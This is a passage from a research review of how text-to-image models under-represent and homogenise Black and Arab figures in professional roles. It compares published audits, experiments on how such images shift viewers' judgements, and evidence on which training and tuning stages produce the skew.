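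OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares GPT-4o's built-in image generator with DALL-E 3. In this comparison, GPT-4o drew more varied people and scored higher on entropy, although some skew towards default groups remained. The entropy score does not show whether Black or Arab figures appeared more often.

OpenAI also describes several safety layers for a later model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, including classifiers that block forbidden requests and a final check of each picture. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the core safety system of the September 2026 version is based on the same foundations. These checks examine one request or picture at a time, so they cannot detect a shortage of Black doctors across many pictures.

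Independent researchers have tested many recent commercial models, but often with prompts that specify ethnicity. For example, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 systems, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Its main prompts named one of 14 racial, ethnic or national groups, so the researchers determined how often each group appeared.

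### The audits side by side

The table gives the published shares where possible. Entries such as "5% or less" are upper limits based on the shares of other groups. "Not measured" means the audit had no suitable category.

| Audit | Model | Roles | Labeller | Middle Eastern category? | Black share | Middle Eastern share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Early Stable Diffusion | Software developers | CLIP | No | 1% or less | Not measured |
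| Bloomberg | Early Stable Diffusion | 14 jobs | Skin-tone software | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Porikli and Porikli | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | High-income / low-income | People | Yes | 12% / 17% | 3% / 0% |
| Porikli and Porikli | FLUX.1 | High-income / low-income | People | Yes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gupta and Brown | Four Stable Diffusion versions | 20 occupations | DeepFace | Yes | 9.7% | 8.9% |
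| Sufian and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Lawyers | Nine people | Yes | 27% | 13% or less |
| Sufian and colleagues | SD XL | Ten professions | Nine people | Yes | Rare, no overall figure | Rare, no overall figure |
| Sufian and colleagues | FLUX.1 | Chief executives | Nine people | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Sufian and colleagues | Kandinsky 3.0 | Caregivers | Nine people | Yes | 75% | 25% or less |
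| Sufian and colleagues | Qwen-Image | Nine professions | Nine people | Yes | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| Klassert and colleagues | DALL-E 3 | 151 occupations, in English | FairFace | No | 16.2% | Not measured |
| Klassert and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 151 occupations, in English | FairFace | No | 8.3% | Not measured |
| Klassert and colleagues | Midjourney 6.1 | 151 occupations, in English | FairFace | No | 7.7% | Not measured |
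| Klassert and colleagues | Playground 2.5 | 151 occupations, in English | FairFace | No | 4.2% | Not measured |
| Klassert and colleagues | FLUX.1 | 151 occupations, in English | FairFace | No | 4.0% | Not measured |
| Raza and colleagues | Imagen 4 and Grok-2 | Chief executives, nurses, software engineers | People | Yes, but not in the published shares | 0% | Not published |
| Mucher and colleagues | Imagen 4 Fast | Jobs, places and surnames | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | About 1% | Not measured |
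| Balestri | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | No job named | DeepFace | Yes | 0% | 1.4% |
| Balestri | GPT Image 1.5 | No job named | DeepFace | Yes | 2.4% | 0% |

The audits used different jobs and labellers, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. Even results for the same model can cover very different ranges of jobs, such as only chief executives in one row and 151 occupations in another.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

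The best evidence on successive versions comes from Gupta and Brown, who used the same prompts and settings for four generations of Stable Diffusion. The White share rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while the Asian share fell slightly. All other groups together made up 25% of the pictures in the oldest version and 23% in the newest, so there was no general improvement for Black and Middle Eastern figures, although one group may have gained at the expense of another. DeepFace's errors make the individual shares doubtful, but they affect the comparison less if they are similar across versions.

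The difference between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1 was much larger. Porikli and Porikli found that the White share rose from 70% to 96% in high-income roles and from 43% to 88% in low-income ones. The gap between the two kinds of job narrowed from 27 to 8 percentage points, but only because FLUX.1 drew nearly everyone as White. An audit that measured only this gap would count the change as an improvement.

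In other newer models, the dominant group has changed. Stable Diffusion 3 drew mostly Asian software engineers in Fadahunsi and colleagues' experiment, and Qwen-Image's figures were almost entirely East Asian. These models no longer consistently default to White figures, but Black people's share is still not close to equal.

OpenAI's models may have improved for a time. Bianchi and colleagues noticed a range of skin tones in DALL-E 2's pictures of workers and credited OpenAI's safeguards. Naik and Nushi, however, found no Black people in DALL-E 2's pictures for most occupations. By either account, DALL-E 3's Black share of 16% looks respectable. But about 97% of GPT Image 1.5's figures were White in Balestri's audit. When GPT Image 2 drew a software engineer alone, the engineer had light skin 84% of the time.

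This apparent reversal may be partly due to differences between the tests. The DALL-E 3 audit used job titles and FairFace, while Balestri used prompts without a job and DeepFace. How each product rewrites prompts could also matter. A fair comparison would run the same job prompts on DALL-E 3, GPT Image 1.5 and ChatGPT Images 2.5, and have the same people label all the pictures.

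## How Black and Arab figures are drawn, and how viewers respond

The measures described so far use only the label on each figure. If a quarter of a model's engineers are labelled "Arab", the model meets the standard of equal shares, even if all of those figures look like the same bearded man. Researchers call it homogenisation when the members of a group are drawn as if they all looked alike.

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) measured frequency and homogenisation in SD XL images, then tested how such images affect viewers. The numbers here come from this 2024 preprint, not the journal version in *Scientific Reports* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025).

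### Who appears in 32 jobs

AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures for each of 32 jobs. Their prompts asked for a close-up headshot of the worker and named no ethnicity or gender. A program they had trained on FairFace's photographs then assigned each face to one of six ethnic groups. It chose the correct group for 78% of FairFace's test photographs and for 88% of SD XL pictures whose prompts named a group.

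| Job | White | Black | Middle Eastern | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer engineer | 28.3% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 1.6% |
| Programmer | 50.5% | 15.7% | 18.1% | 0.6% |
| Doctor | 62.3% | 6.1% | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| Manager | 65.2% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 4.9% |
| Accountant | 80.5% | 2.8% | 14.9% | 9.3% |
| Nurse | 64.3% | 23.6% | 3.0% | 99.3% |
| Secretary | 77.6% | 9.4% | 2.3% | 96.5% |
| Cleaner | 14.1% | 53.5% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
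| Security guard | 7.0% | 87.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Garbage collector | 28.3% | 18.3% | 37.7% | 0.3% |

With six groups, an equal share is 16.7%. Among the programmers and computer engineers in SD XL's images, Black figures come close to that share and Middle Eastern figures exceed it, so by this count the model hardly under-represented either group.

This conflicts sharply with Fadahunsi and colleagues' experiment, in which nearly all of SD XL's software engineers belonged to one group, and with the mostly White figures that Sufian and colleagues' annotators saw. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because programs usually recognise Black faces fairly well. The prompts probably matter too. AlDahoul and colleagues asked for "ultra quality, sharp focus" and told the model to avoid cartoons and low quality, among other things. Nobody seems to have run both sets of prompts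 and had the same labeller judge the results.

The share of Black figures varied widely by occupation. They made up 33% of the pictures for "a photo of a person", but only 6% of doctors and 3% of accountants. More than half of the cleaners, janitors and soldiers were Black. The pattern was different for Middle Eastern figures, whose share was highest among garbage collectors, followed by tailors, doctors and computer engineers. Few security guards looked Middle Eastern.

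The Middle Eastern shares are less reliable than the Black ones. The Middle Eastern share was at most 3.1% in each of the six jobs for which SD XL drew mostly women, but higher than 3.1% in 24 of the other 26 jobs. Either SD XL rarely draws Middle Eastern women unless a prompt asks for them, or the program tends to label men with dark beards as Middle Eastern.

The program may also have confused Middle Eastern figures with Latino ones. When the researchers adjusted SD XL to draw all six groups equally often, the program labelled 28% of the doctors Middle Eastern and 6% Latino, although each share should have been about 17%. Viewers recruited by Wei and colleagues more often confused Middle Eastern faces with Indian ones. For computer engineers, the combined Indian and Middle Eastern share of 46% is therefore more reliable than either share alone.

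### How alike the faces are

To measure homogenisation, AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of the six groups and compared the lists of numbers that their program derived from the faces. If $e_i$ is the list for picture $i$ and a group has $n$ pictures, the score for that picture is its average cosine similarity to all the others in the group:

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert e_j \rVert}$$

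The similarity is 1 for two identical faces and near 0 for two faces with nothing in common, so a high average means the members of a group look alike. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average of 0.61, followed by Black faces and then White faces.

Because the program crops each picture to the face, this score reflects features such as beards more than robes. The evidence on clothing is weaker. The researchers looked through what they call a "very small" random sample of Middle Eastern figures and saw that the men all had beards and brown skin and that the women appeared to wear traditional clothes. In their abstract, they state more broadly that SD XL depicts nearly all Middle Eastern men in traditional attire, but they do not report how many figures in the full set had beards, robes or headscarves.

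A more basic problem is that face-recognition networks can be worse at telling people apart within some groups, even in photographs of real people. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, found that a commercial system wrongly matched photographs of different people about three times as often when both people were Black, or both Middle Eastern, as when both were White. Some of the similarity among SD XL's Middle Eastern faces could therefore come from the network that measured it.

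The similarity between generated Middle Eastern faces cannot all come from the network used to measure it. When AlDahoul and colleagues trained SD XL further on varied photographs from Flickr, the average similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.41, measured with the same network.

Geradts also makes a comparison with real people, which the SD XL study does not. The project required passport photos of imaginary people from 18 ancestry groups, with randomly chosen hair, glasses, build and skin tone. Even with these varied descriptions, Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African faces from one model, Z-Image-Turbo, because they were nearly identical to others, compared with 26% of the Northern European faces.

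Another model, Qwen-Image, generated faces that were more uniform than photographs of real people, and this excess uniformity was 2.2 times as large for non-White groups as for White ones. For FLUX.2 klein the ratio was only 1.1, although its faces were more uniform overall. The homogenisation of non-White faces is therefore not just a measurement error, but its size depends heavily on the model.

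The results for skin tone are similar. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) examines how Stable Diffusion depicts people with stigmatised identities, including racial and ethnic ones. Skin tones varied about 30% less in pictures from SD XL than in pictures from earlier versions, and they varied least when the prompt named a race or ethnicity.

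These comparisons mostly use prompts that name the group, which may bring out the stereotype. Mucher and colleagues avoided this by using jobs, places and surnames in their prompts instead. In all three models they tested, the pictures labelled Black were the most alike. This is the most relevant result for neutral prompts, but Imagen 4 Fast produced very few pictures labelled Black, and if many of them came from the same few prompts, that alone would make them more similar.

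### What six pictures do to viewers' estimates

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Each person saw six pictures, answered questions about each, and then estimated a percentage. For each of the four percentage questions, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. The table compares their estimates with those of the people who saw the pictures.

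| Participants estimated the share of | After typical SD XL pictures | After more varied pictures |
|---|---|---|
| US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | Six White workers: no significant change | One worker from each of six groups: lower |
| US accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Six men: higher | Three men and three women: lower |
| Middle Eastern men who have beards | Six bearded men: higher | Men with varying facial hair: lower |
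| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with covered heads: higher | Three with covered heads, three without: lower |

Only the experiment with chefs, dietitians and journalists concerned ethnicity at work. The all-White pictures did not change participants' estimates of the White share in that experiment, perhaps because participants already assumed that most of these workers were White. The researchers' general conclusion that biased pictures increase racial bias therefore rests on the questions about beards and head coverings. For professions, they showed only that varied pictures lower the estimated White share.

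A lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Most US journalists are White, and a set of pictures in which only one of the six journalists is White could easily push estimates below the true share. The procedure may also have exaggerated the effect. Participants had to state the apparent race of each figure before estimating the White share, which drew their attention to race and may have suggested what the experiment was about.

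The researchers present the sizes of these effects only as box plots with significance levels. They asked for the estimates immediately after showing the pictures and did not contact the participants again, so the experiments do not show how long the changes lasted.

### Choosing a financial manager

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers shifted participants' choices towards White men. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants looked at photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times before seeing the generated pictures and 100 times afterwards.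 A control group saw abstract fractal patterns instead of the generated pictures.

| Person chosen | Before generated pictures | After generated pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

White men's share of choices rose by about six percentage points. The shares for Black men and Black women each fell by about one point, a small drop in absolute terms, but Black men started at only 6.6%. The change in how often participants chose White men differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount, and Glickman and Sharot found the same pattern in a follow-up experiment.

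Gender accounts for part of the shift, because the generated managers were overwhelmingly men as well as White. The shift toward White men was significant relative to Black men and all three groups of women, but narrowly missed significance relative to Asian men. The experiment still provides the best evidence that skewed pictures of a profession can make viewers less likely to associate it with Black people, although the people viewers could choose from included no one Middle Eastern.

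### From a short experiment to daily exposure

Participants in the financial manager experiment saw three pictures at a time for 1.5 seconds. Glickman and Sharot chose this length because people scrolling on a phone look at an image for about 1.7 seconds on average. Each viewing was therefore realistic, but a single session cannot reproduce months of seeing such pictures while also seeing photographs of real workers and meeting real colleagues.

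Repetition might make the effect stronger. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw answers from a program biased towards "sad". Their own "sad" answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. But this was also a single session, and the task didn't involve ethnicity or jobs.

AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, ran similar experiments on 1,800 American participants, using magazine covers and film posters. They found that diverse images could reduce biased perceptions of minorities, and argue that even short-term changes may add up because such media are everywhere. This is plausible, but they did not measure long-term effects. Daily exposure could have a larger effect than these experiments found if the changes accumulate,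 or a smaller one if other experiences cancel them out.

### Do viewers notice the bias?

Viewers might discount pictures they recognise as skewed. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) examines both the pictures and people's reactions to them. In its first study, AI-generated portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics showed almost exclusively White men, most of them older. This supports the general finding for technical roles, but the study gives no separate result for Black or Arab figures.

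Their second study, an experiment with 495 people, varied whether the pictures showed college students or older people and whether the introduction attributed the pictures to AI or to humans. Participants thought pictures of students were less biased when they believed AI had made them. The AI label did not have this effect for pictures of older people, and participants reported more moral outrage when they thought those pictures came from AI. The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea that people consider AI objective. Because it varied age and not ethnicity, it cannot show whether viewers would overlook the absence of Black or Arab engineers.

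A post about the same research project, bidt's *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, reports preliminary findings that people consider AI systems fairer than human creators but think AI-generated content needs closer checking. Related work by Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) covers 1,344 images but concerns only gender.

In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments, viewers' estimates hardly depended on whether the caption credited the pictures to AI or to an artist. This is compatible with Messingschlager and Appel's results, because judging whether a picture is biased is different from estimating how many men have beards. A label may change what people think of a picture without reducing its influence on them.

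Direct information about bias has a clearer effect on trust. In *GLEaN* (2026), participants' average trust rating for AI outputs fell from 3.64 to 3.13 after they saw evidence of bias in a text-to-image model. Their belief that AI treats groups equally fell even more.

### Arab figures in technical roles

None of these experiments tested how viewers respond to Arab figures in technical roles. The questions about Middle Eastern men and women were about beards and head coverings, and the people in those pictures had no stated job. In the experiment on professions, the varied sets included one Middle Eastern chef, dietitian or journalist, but participants estimated only the share of White workers.

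The image measurements have a similar gap. AlDahoul and colleagues counted Middle Eastern programmers and computer engineers, but measured homogenisation in separate sets of pictures, one for each ethnic group. They do not report how much the 1,806 programmers labelled Middle Eastern resembled one another.

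## Where the gap arises inside the model

Several stages of a text-to-image system could make Black and Arab engineers rare in its output: the training pictures and their captions, the filters that select them, the text encoder, the sampling settings, and later tuning on pictures people prefer. Fadahunsi and colleagues hypothesize that imbalanced training data is the cause. Sufian and colleagues place the bias in the latent space, a model's compressed internal representation of pictures. Both studies measured only finished pictures, so neither can confirm where the bias arises.

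Other researchers have studied the individual stages, but most of their evidence concerns gender, and the studies that cover ethnicity often leave out Arab figures.

### Who appears in the training pictures

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most complete count. LAION-400M contains about 400 million web pictures with mostly English captions. It is smaller than LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's early training data, but the researchers expect the two to have similar contents. They detected 200 million people who appeared large enough in the pictures to label, and trained a classifier to label each person's apparent ethnicity.

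The classifier labelled more than half of these people "unclear" and about 28% White. Black people were the next largest group, at about 7% of the total and at least 14% of those with a definite label. Only a small fraction were labelled Middle Eastern. Agreement between the classifier and two human annotators was about as high as agreement between the annotators themselves (kappa 0.64 and 0.65), and disagreements often involved White, Latino and Middle Eastern people.

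A share of 14% is low, but it is well above the 9% maximum for Black and Arab figures combined in Stable Diffusion 2's images of software engineers. The overall make-up of the training data therefore cannot explain the gap by itself. Either the training pictures of engineers are much whiter than those of people in general, or later stages widen the gap.

Nobody seems to have published a count of Black and Arab people among LAION pictures whose captions name a profession. Such a count would help to decide between these explanations. Girrbach and colleagues tried to link the ethnic make-up of pictures paired with particular words to bias in trained models, but their results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with pictures of non-White people.

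*Bias in Generative AI* (2024) offers a rough substitute. It used DeepFace to label Google images of occupations and found that 5.41% of the people were Black. The shares in AI-generated portraits were 9% for Midjourney, 5% for Stable Diffusion and 2% for DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion's share did not differ significantly from Google's, as one would expect if the model reproduced what is on the web. However, more than half of Stable Diffusion's figures were labelled Asian, so the match for Black figures may be a coincidence.

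What the pictures show may matter as much as how many there are. In LAION-400M, the topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men include Islam, weapons and the military, and those associated with Black men include basketball and football. Among pictures whose captions contain a crime-related word, Middle Eastern people make up about three times their usual share, and Black people about one and a half times theirs. A model trained on these pictures could learn to draw Arab men without linking them to engineering. This is consistent with the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which drew mostly Middle Eastern figures for "terrorist" and very few for well-paid jobs.

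English captions narrow the sources further, since a photograph of an engineer in Cairo with only an Arabic caption is left out of an English-only collection. Girrbach and colleagues counted how many pictures of people had captions naming each country. The United States came first with 603,457 pictures, and no Arab or African country was in the top ten. But India came a close second, so English captions do not exclude every country outside the West.

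### What the filters remove

Developers usually train on a selection of the pictures they collect. One common tool for choosing them is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how good a picture looks. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined which pictures pass the widely used threshold of 6.5. Pictures with captions mentioning women, Hindus or Christians were more likely to pass, and those with captions mentioning men, Jews or Muslims were more likely to fail.

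This probably reduces the number of Arabs in the selected data, but it is an indirect measure. Most Muslims are not Arabs, and few captions mention anyone's religion.

Skin colour alone does not seem to explain what the predictor rejects. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened only the skin in 210 photographs of real faces. The predictor generally gave the unaltered photograph the highest score, and choosing the highest-scoring of four versions hardly changed the average skin tone. When Xu repeated the test with faces generated by SD XL, the predictor appeared to strongly prefer darker skin. Audits that use only generated faces can therefore be badly misleading. Xu's test did not cover hair, facial features or clothing, which the predictor could still favour or penalise.

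Another common filter uses CLIP to discard pictures that match their captions poorly. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited this method on DataComp CommonPool, another large web collection, and found that it removed some already rare groups at higher rates than common ones, which the study calls "exclusion amplification".

Neither audit trained an image model on the data before and after filtering. The filters probably make the imbalance worse for some groups, but the effect on the share of Black or Arab engineers is unknown.

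### Amplification and the mismatch between captions and prompts

Amplification means a model's output is more skewed than its training data. If 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women but only 10% of the generated engineers are, the model seems to have amplified the imbalance.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed that much of this apparent amplification comes from an unfair comparison. They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were trained on the 2.3 billion English-captioned images in LAION-5B. For each occupation, they took 500 training images whose captions named it and generated 500 images from each of four neutral prompts. They compared how far the share of women in each set was from 50%.

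Captions often state a person's gender, especially when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. A prompt that doesn't mention gender resembles the captions that leave it out, and women make up a smaller share of the mechanics in those pictures than in the training data overall. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

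| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The 0.68 in the last row understates the amplification, because more than half of the captions state the person's gender and the model follows them. For captions that do not state gender, the figure was 2.05.

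These results concern only gender, but the same thing could happen with ethnicity. Suppose that 80 of 100 training pictures of engineers show White people and 20 show Black people, and that captions mention ethnicity for half of the Black engineers but none of the White ones. Of the 90 pictures captioned just "engineer", only 10 show a Black person. A model that matched these captions and pictures perfectly would show a Black person in 11% of its images for the prompt "engineer", although 20% of the engineers in the training pictures are Black. It is an open question how often LAION captions mention the ethnicity of Black or Arab workers.

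Even with both restrictions, the remaining amplification depended on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" a worker and 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" one. Fadahunsi and colleagues began every prompt with "photo portrait", so their wording may have made the skew unusually strong.

Later work suggests that a model's output follows its training data closely but not exactly. Girrbach and colleagues compared LAION-400M with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 for more than two thousand words that describe people. The share of women in the training pictures for a word accounted for about 64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated ones. The researchers suspect that the models push moderate imbalances towards the extremes, and they note that many words that appear mostly with women in the training data still produced mostly pictures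 of men. The models may therefore amplify some imbalances in the data, at least for gender.

### The text encoder

Seshadri and colleagues could not measure how much of the remaining skew comes from CLIP, the text encoder in the models they tested, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. However, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that CLIP linked "attorney" with White people, "porter" with Black people and "historian" with Middle Eastern people. The vectors for "attorney" could therefore favour White figures before the image network runs.

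*CLIP the Bias* (2024) tested where such associations come from by training CLIP models on different data. Balancing the data reduced the models' tendency to favour "man" over "woman", while adding more data made little difference. The data used in the last tenth of training had an especially strong effect. This is good evidence that training data causes bias in the encoder, but the experiment covered only gender and generated no images.

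Other researchers have changed the encoder's output in trained image models. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, reduced gender and racial bias in Stable Diffusion by adjusting only the text vectors. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) similarly added vectors for "white", "black", "asian" and "indian" to the text representation in FLUX, but had no vector for Arabs. In some newer models, a language model encodes the prompt, and *Aligned but Stereotypical?* found that changing only the language model's system prompt reduced ethnic bias.

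These experiments prove that text vectors can control apparent ethnicity, but not that they cause the gap. A strong signal for "Black" would produce more Black figures even if the original skew came entirely from the image network. To test the cause, researchers would have to train the same image network twice, once with a biased text encoder and once with a balanced one.

### Guidance and the denoising steps

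Guidance could widen an imbalance in the training data. Suppose 70% of the training pictures captioned "software engineer" show White people and 30% Black people, while pictures of people in general are split evenly. At a guidance scale of 3.5, half of Stable Diffusion 3's default, the idealised formula gives a ratio of White to Black figures of (70/30)^3.5, or about 19 to 1. The generated figures would then be 95% White and 5% Black.

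The result also depends on the pictures of people in general. If the ratio of White to Black people is $a$ in general and $r$ in pictures of the profession, the output ratio at guidance scale $w$ is

$$a\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^{w}$$

The table shows the resulting White and Black percentages when the profession is split 70/30.

| Guidance scale | General split 50/50 | General split 60/40 | General split 70/30 |
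|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70/30 | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| 2 | 84/16 | 78/22 | 70/30 |
| 3.5 | 95/5 | 88/12 | 70/30 |
| 7 | 99.7/0.3 | 97/3 | 70/30 |

In this simple model, guidance exaggerates only the difference between the profession and people in general, so it adds no ethnic skew if the two have the same ethnic make-up. This limits how much guidance can explain, because much of the ethnic skew in Fadahunsi and colleagues' experiment appeared even without the job title. But guidance exaggerates associations with every part of the prompt, so if "photo portrait" is associated with White faces in the training data, guidance would strengthen that link too.

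D'Aloisio and colleagues reduced Stable Diffusion 3's ethnic skew by changing only its sampling settings, which is some direct evidence that sampling affects ethnicity. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) uses pictures of lawyers to study how sampling settings affect gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1. It compares the settings only with each other, not with the training data, because the mismatch between captions and prompts makes the true gender split in LAION hard to estimate. *Stay Fair!* (2026) examines race at several guidance scales, but it sorts figures into White, Black, Asian and Indian, so it cannot show how guidance affects the representation of Arab figures.

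Researchers have also looked for where the image network represents ethnicity. *FairGen* (2024) found directions in Stable Diffusion 2.1's internal features that change a figure's apparent race, although its classifier put Middle Eastern, Latino and White people in one group. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* applies a different demographic vector to each person once their positions in the image are set, and continues for the remaining steps. This works in both FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the layout of a scene does not fix the ethnicity of the people in it. Like the experiments with text vectors, these methods show where developers can change ethnicity, which is not necessarily where the gap starts.

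In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise that would make unmodified models produce a doctor from a chosen group when given the neutral prompt "A photo of a doctor". They obtained Black, Asian, Latino and White figures this way. The models can evidently produce a Black doctor when the prompt doesn't specify race, but ordinary random noise seldom leads to one.

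### Tuning on pictures that people prefer

After the main training, many developers tune an image model to produce pictures that people like. People compare pictures made from the same prompt, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the image model so that its pictures score higher with the reward model.

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested how optimizing for these scores changes the people in generated images. They started with pictures of people from different groups, all generated from neutral prompts, and repeatedly adjusted the initial random noise to raise the score, without changing the image models. With two popular reward models, HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the Black figures turned into figures that the researchers' classifier labelled White. White figures nearly always stayed White. When the researchers lowered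 the scores instead, most figures kept their ethnicity, and some non-Black figures became Black.

The classifier relied on CLIP, and HPS is a modified version of CLIP, so the optimisation may have partly exploited quirks the two share. But ImageReward uses a different kind of network and had a similar effect. HPS and ImageReward also ranked pictures of White people highest on average when the researchers compared similar pictures of people from different groups.

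This is strong evidence that some reward models favour White figures over Black ones. The experiment altered individual pictures to raise their scores without retraining a model, so it does not show how much ordinary tuning changes a model. It also had no Arab category.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after tuning and included a Middle Eastern category, but it studied video. Each model generated ten videos of "a person" doing each of 42 everyday activities, such as baking and reading. The paper reports each group's deviation from an equal share, not its count. These deviations convert to whole numbers of videos if an equal share is calculated over only the groups that the model depicted.

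| Model | White | Black | Middle Eastern | East Asian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope (before tuning) | 407 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| InstructVideo (after tuning) | 413 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| VideoCrafter-2 (before tuning) | 374 | 4 | 19 | 21 | 2 |
| T2V-Turbo-V1 (after tuning) | 373 | 0 | 43 | 3 | 1 |

Black figures were almost absent before tuning, so tuning cannot have caused most of the gap in these models. Cai and colleagues report that White dominance fell between VideoCrafter-2 and T2V-Turbo-V1, but it hardly changed in the counts. The published score fell because T2V-Turbo-V1 produced no Black figures. This left fewer groups, which raised the equal share used for comparison.

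The number of Middle Eastern figures more than doubled in the second pair, so tuning may not affect Black and Arab figures in the same way. However, vision-language models assigned the labels, and they often confuse Middle Eastern people with other groups. The Middle Eastern figures may also have come mostly from a few activities, including praying.

Tuning could also make faces more alike within each group. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that several reward models trained on human choices give higher scores to attractive faces, probably because the people who made the choices preferred them. A model tuned on these scores might come to depict engineers with a narrow range of attractive faces. This bias seems to be separate from the bias toward White figures, because ImageReward was less affected by attractiveness but had one of the strongest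 tendencies to turn Black figures White.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce in a few steps what a slower model produces in many. This could narrow the range of faces if the fast model learns the slower model's most common outputs and misses the rare ones.

The evidence that distillation contributes to the gap is weak. Mucher and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a distilled model, was further from US census figures than the other two models they tested, whether the prompts used jobs, places or surnames. But the other two were Google models, so the study did not compare the distilled model with its undistilled version. Sufian and colleagues got more varied results from an undistilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they also used different prompts and labellers, so distillation may not explain the difference.

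### Which explanations have the best support

Training data is the best-supported explanation for the ethnicity gap. White people greatly outnumber Black and Middle Eastern people in the one large collection that researchers have fully labelled. Differences in training data can also explain why models have different defaults. Qwen-Image draws East Asian people in nearly every profession, which a general preference for White faces could not produce, although its training data is not public. The main weakness of this explanation is the lack of a count of ethnicity by profession in the training data.

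Sampling settings come second because changing them has reduced ethnic skew in a real model, although they contain no information about ethnicity and so can only strengthen associations the model already has. Reward models come third for Black figures because they strongly favor White faces, but the effect of this bias during normal tuning is uncertain. The text encoder comes fourth because researchers have shown that it can control ethnicity but not that it causes the gap. Filtering and distillation come last because nobody has measured their effect on the ethnicity of generated workers.

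For Arab figures, only the training data has meaningful support, and even that rests on labels about which people often disagree.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same image model several times and changing one stage at a time. One version would use the original data, and another would use data with equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Arab people in every profession. Others would remove all mentions of ethnicity from the captions, skip the filters or use a text encoder trained on balanced data. The researchers would test each version before and after preference tuning and distillation, at several guidance scales.

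Training that many models would be expensive, but a smaller experiment could use an existing open model. Researchers could select LAION captions that name a profession but no ethnicity, count the Black and Arab people in the matching pictures, and then generate pictures from the same captions at guidance scales of 1 and 7. If the shares matched the data at 1 and fell at 7, guidance would be causing the drop. If they were already lower than in the data at 1, the cause would lie in the encoder, the image network or later tuning. Detecting a fall in the Black share from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 pictures at each setting.

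## Why rewording the prompt leaves the gap in place

Someone who gets only White engineers from an image model may try rewording the prompt, but this usually helps little. New words change the result only if the model associates them with different people, and most neutral phrases seem to have similar ethnic associations.

Most experiments on prompt wording measured only gender, so the evidence about Black figures is largely indirect, and there is even less evidence about Arab figures.

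### Four ways to reword a request

| Change | Example | Possible effect on the default figure |
|---|---|---|
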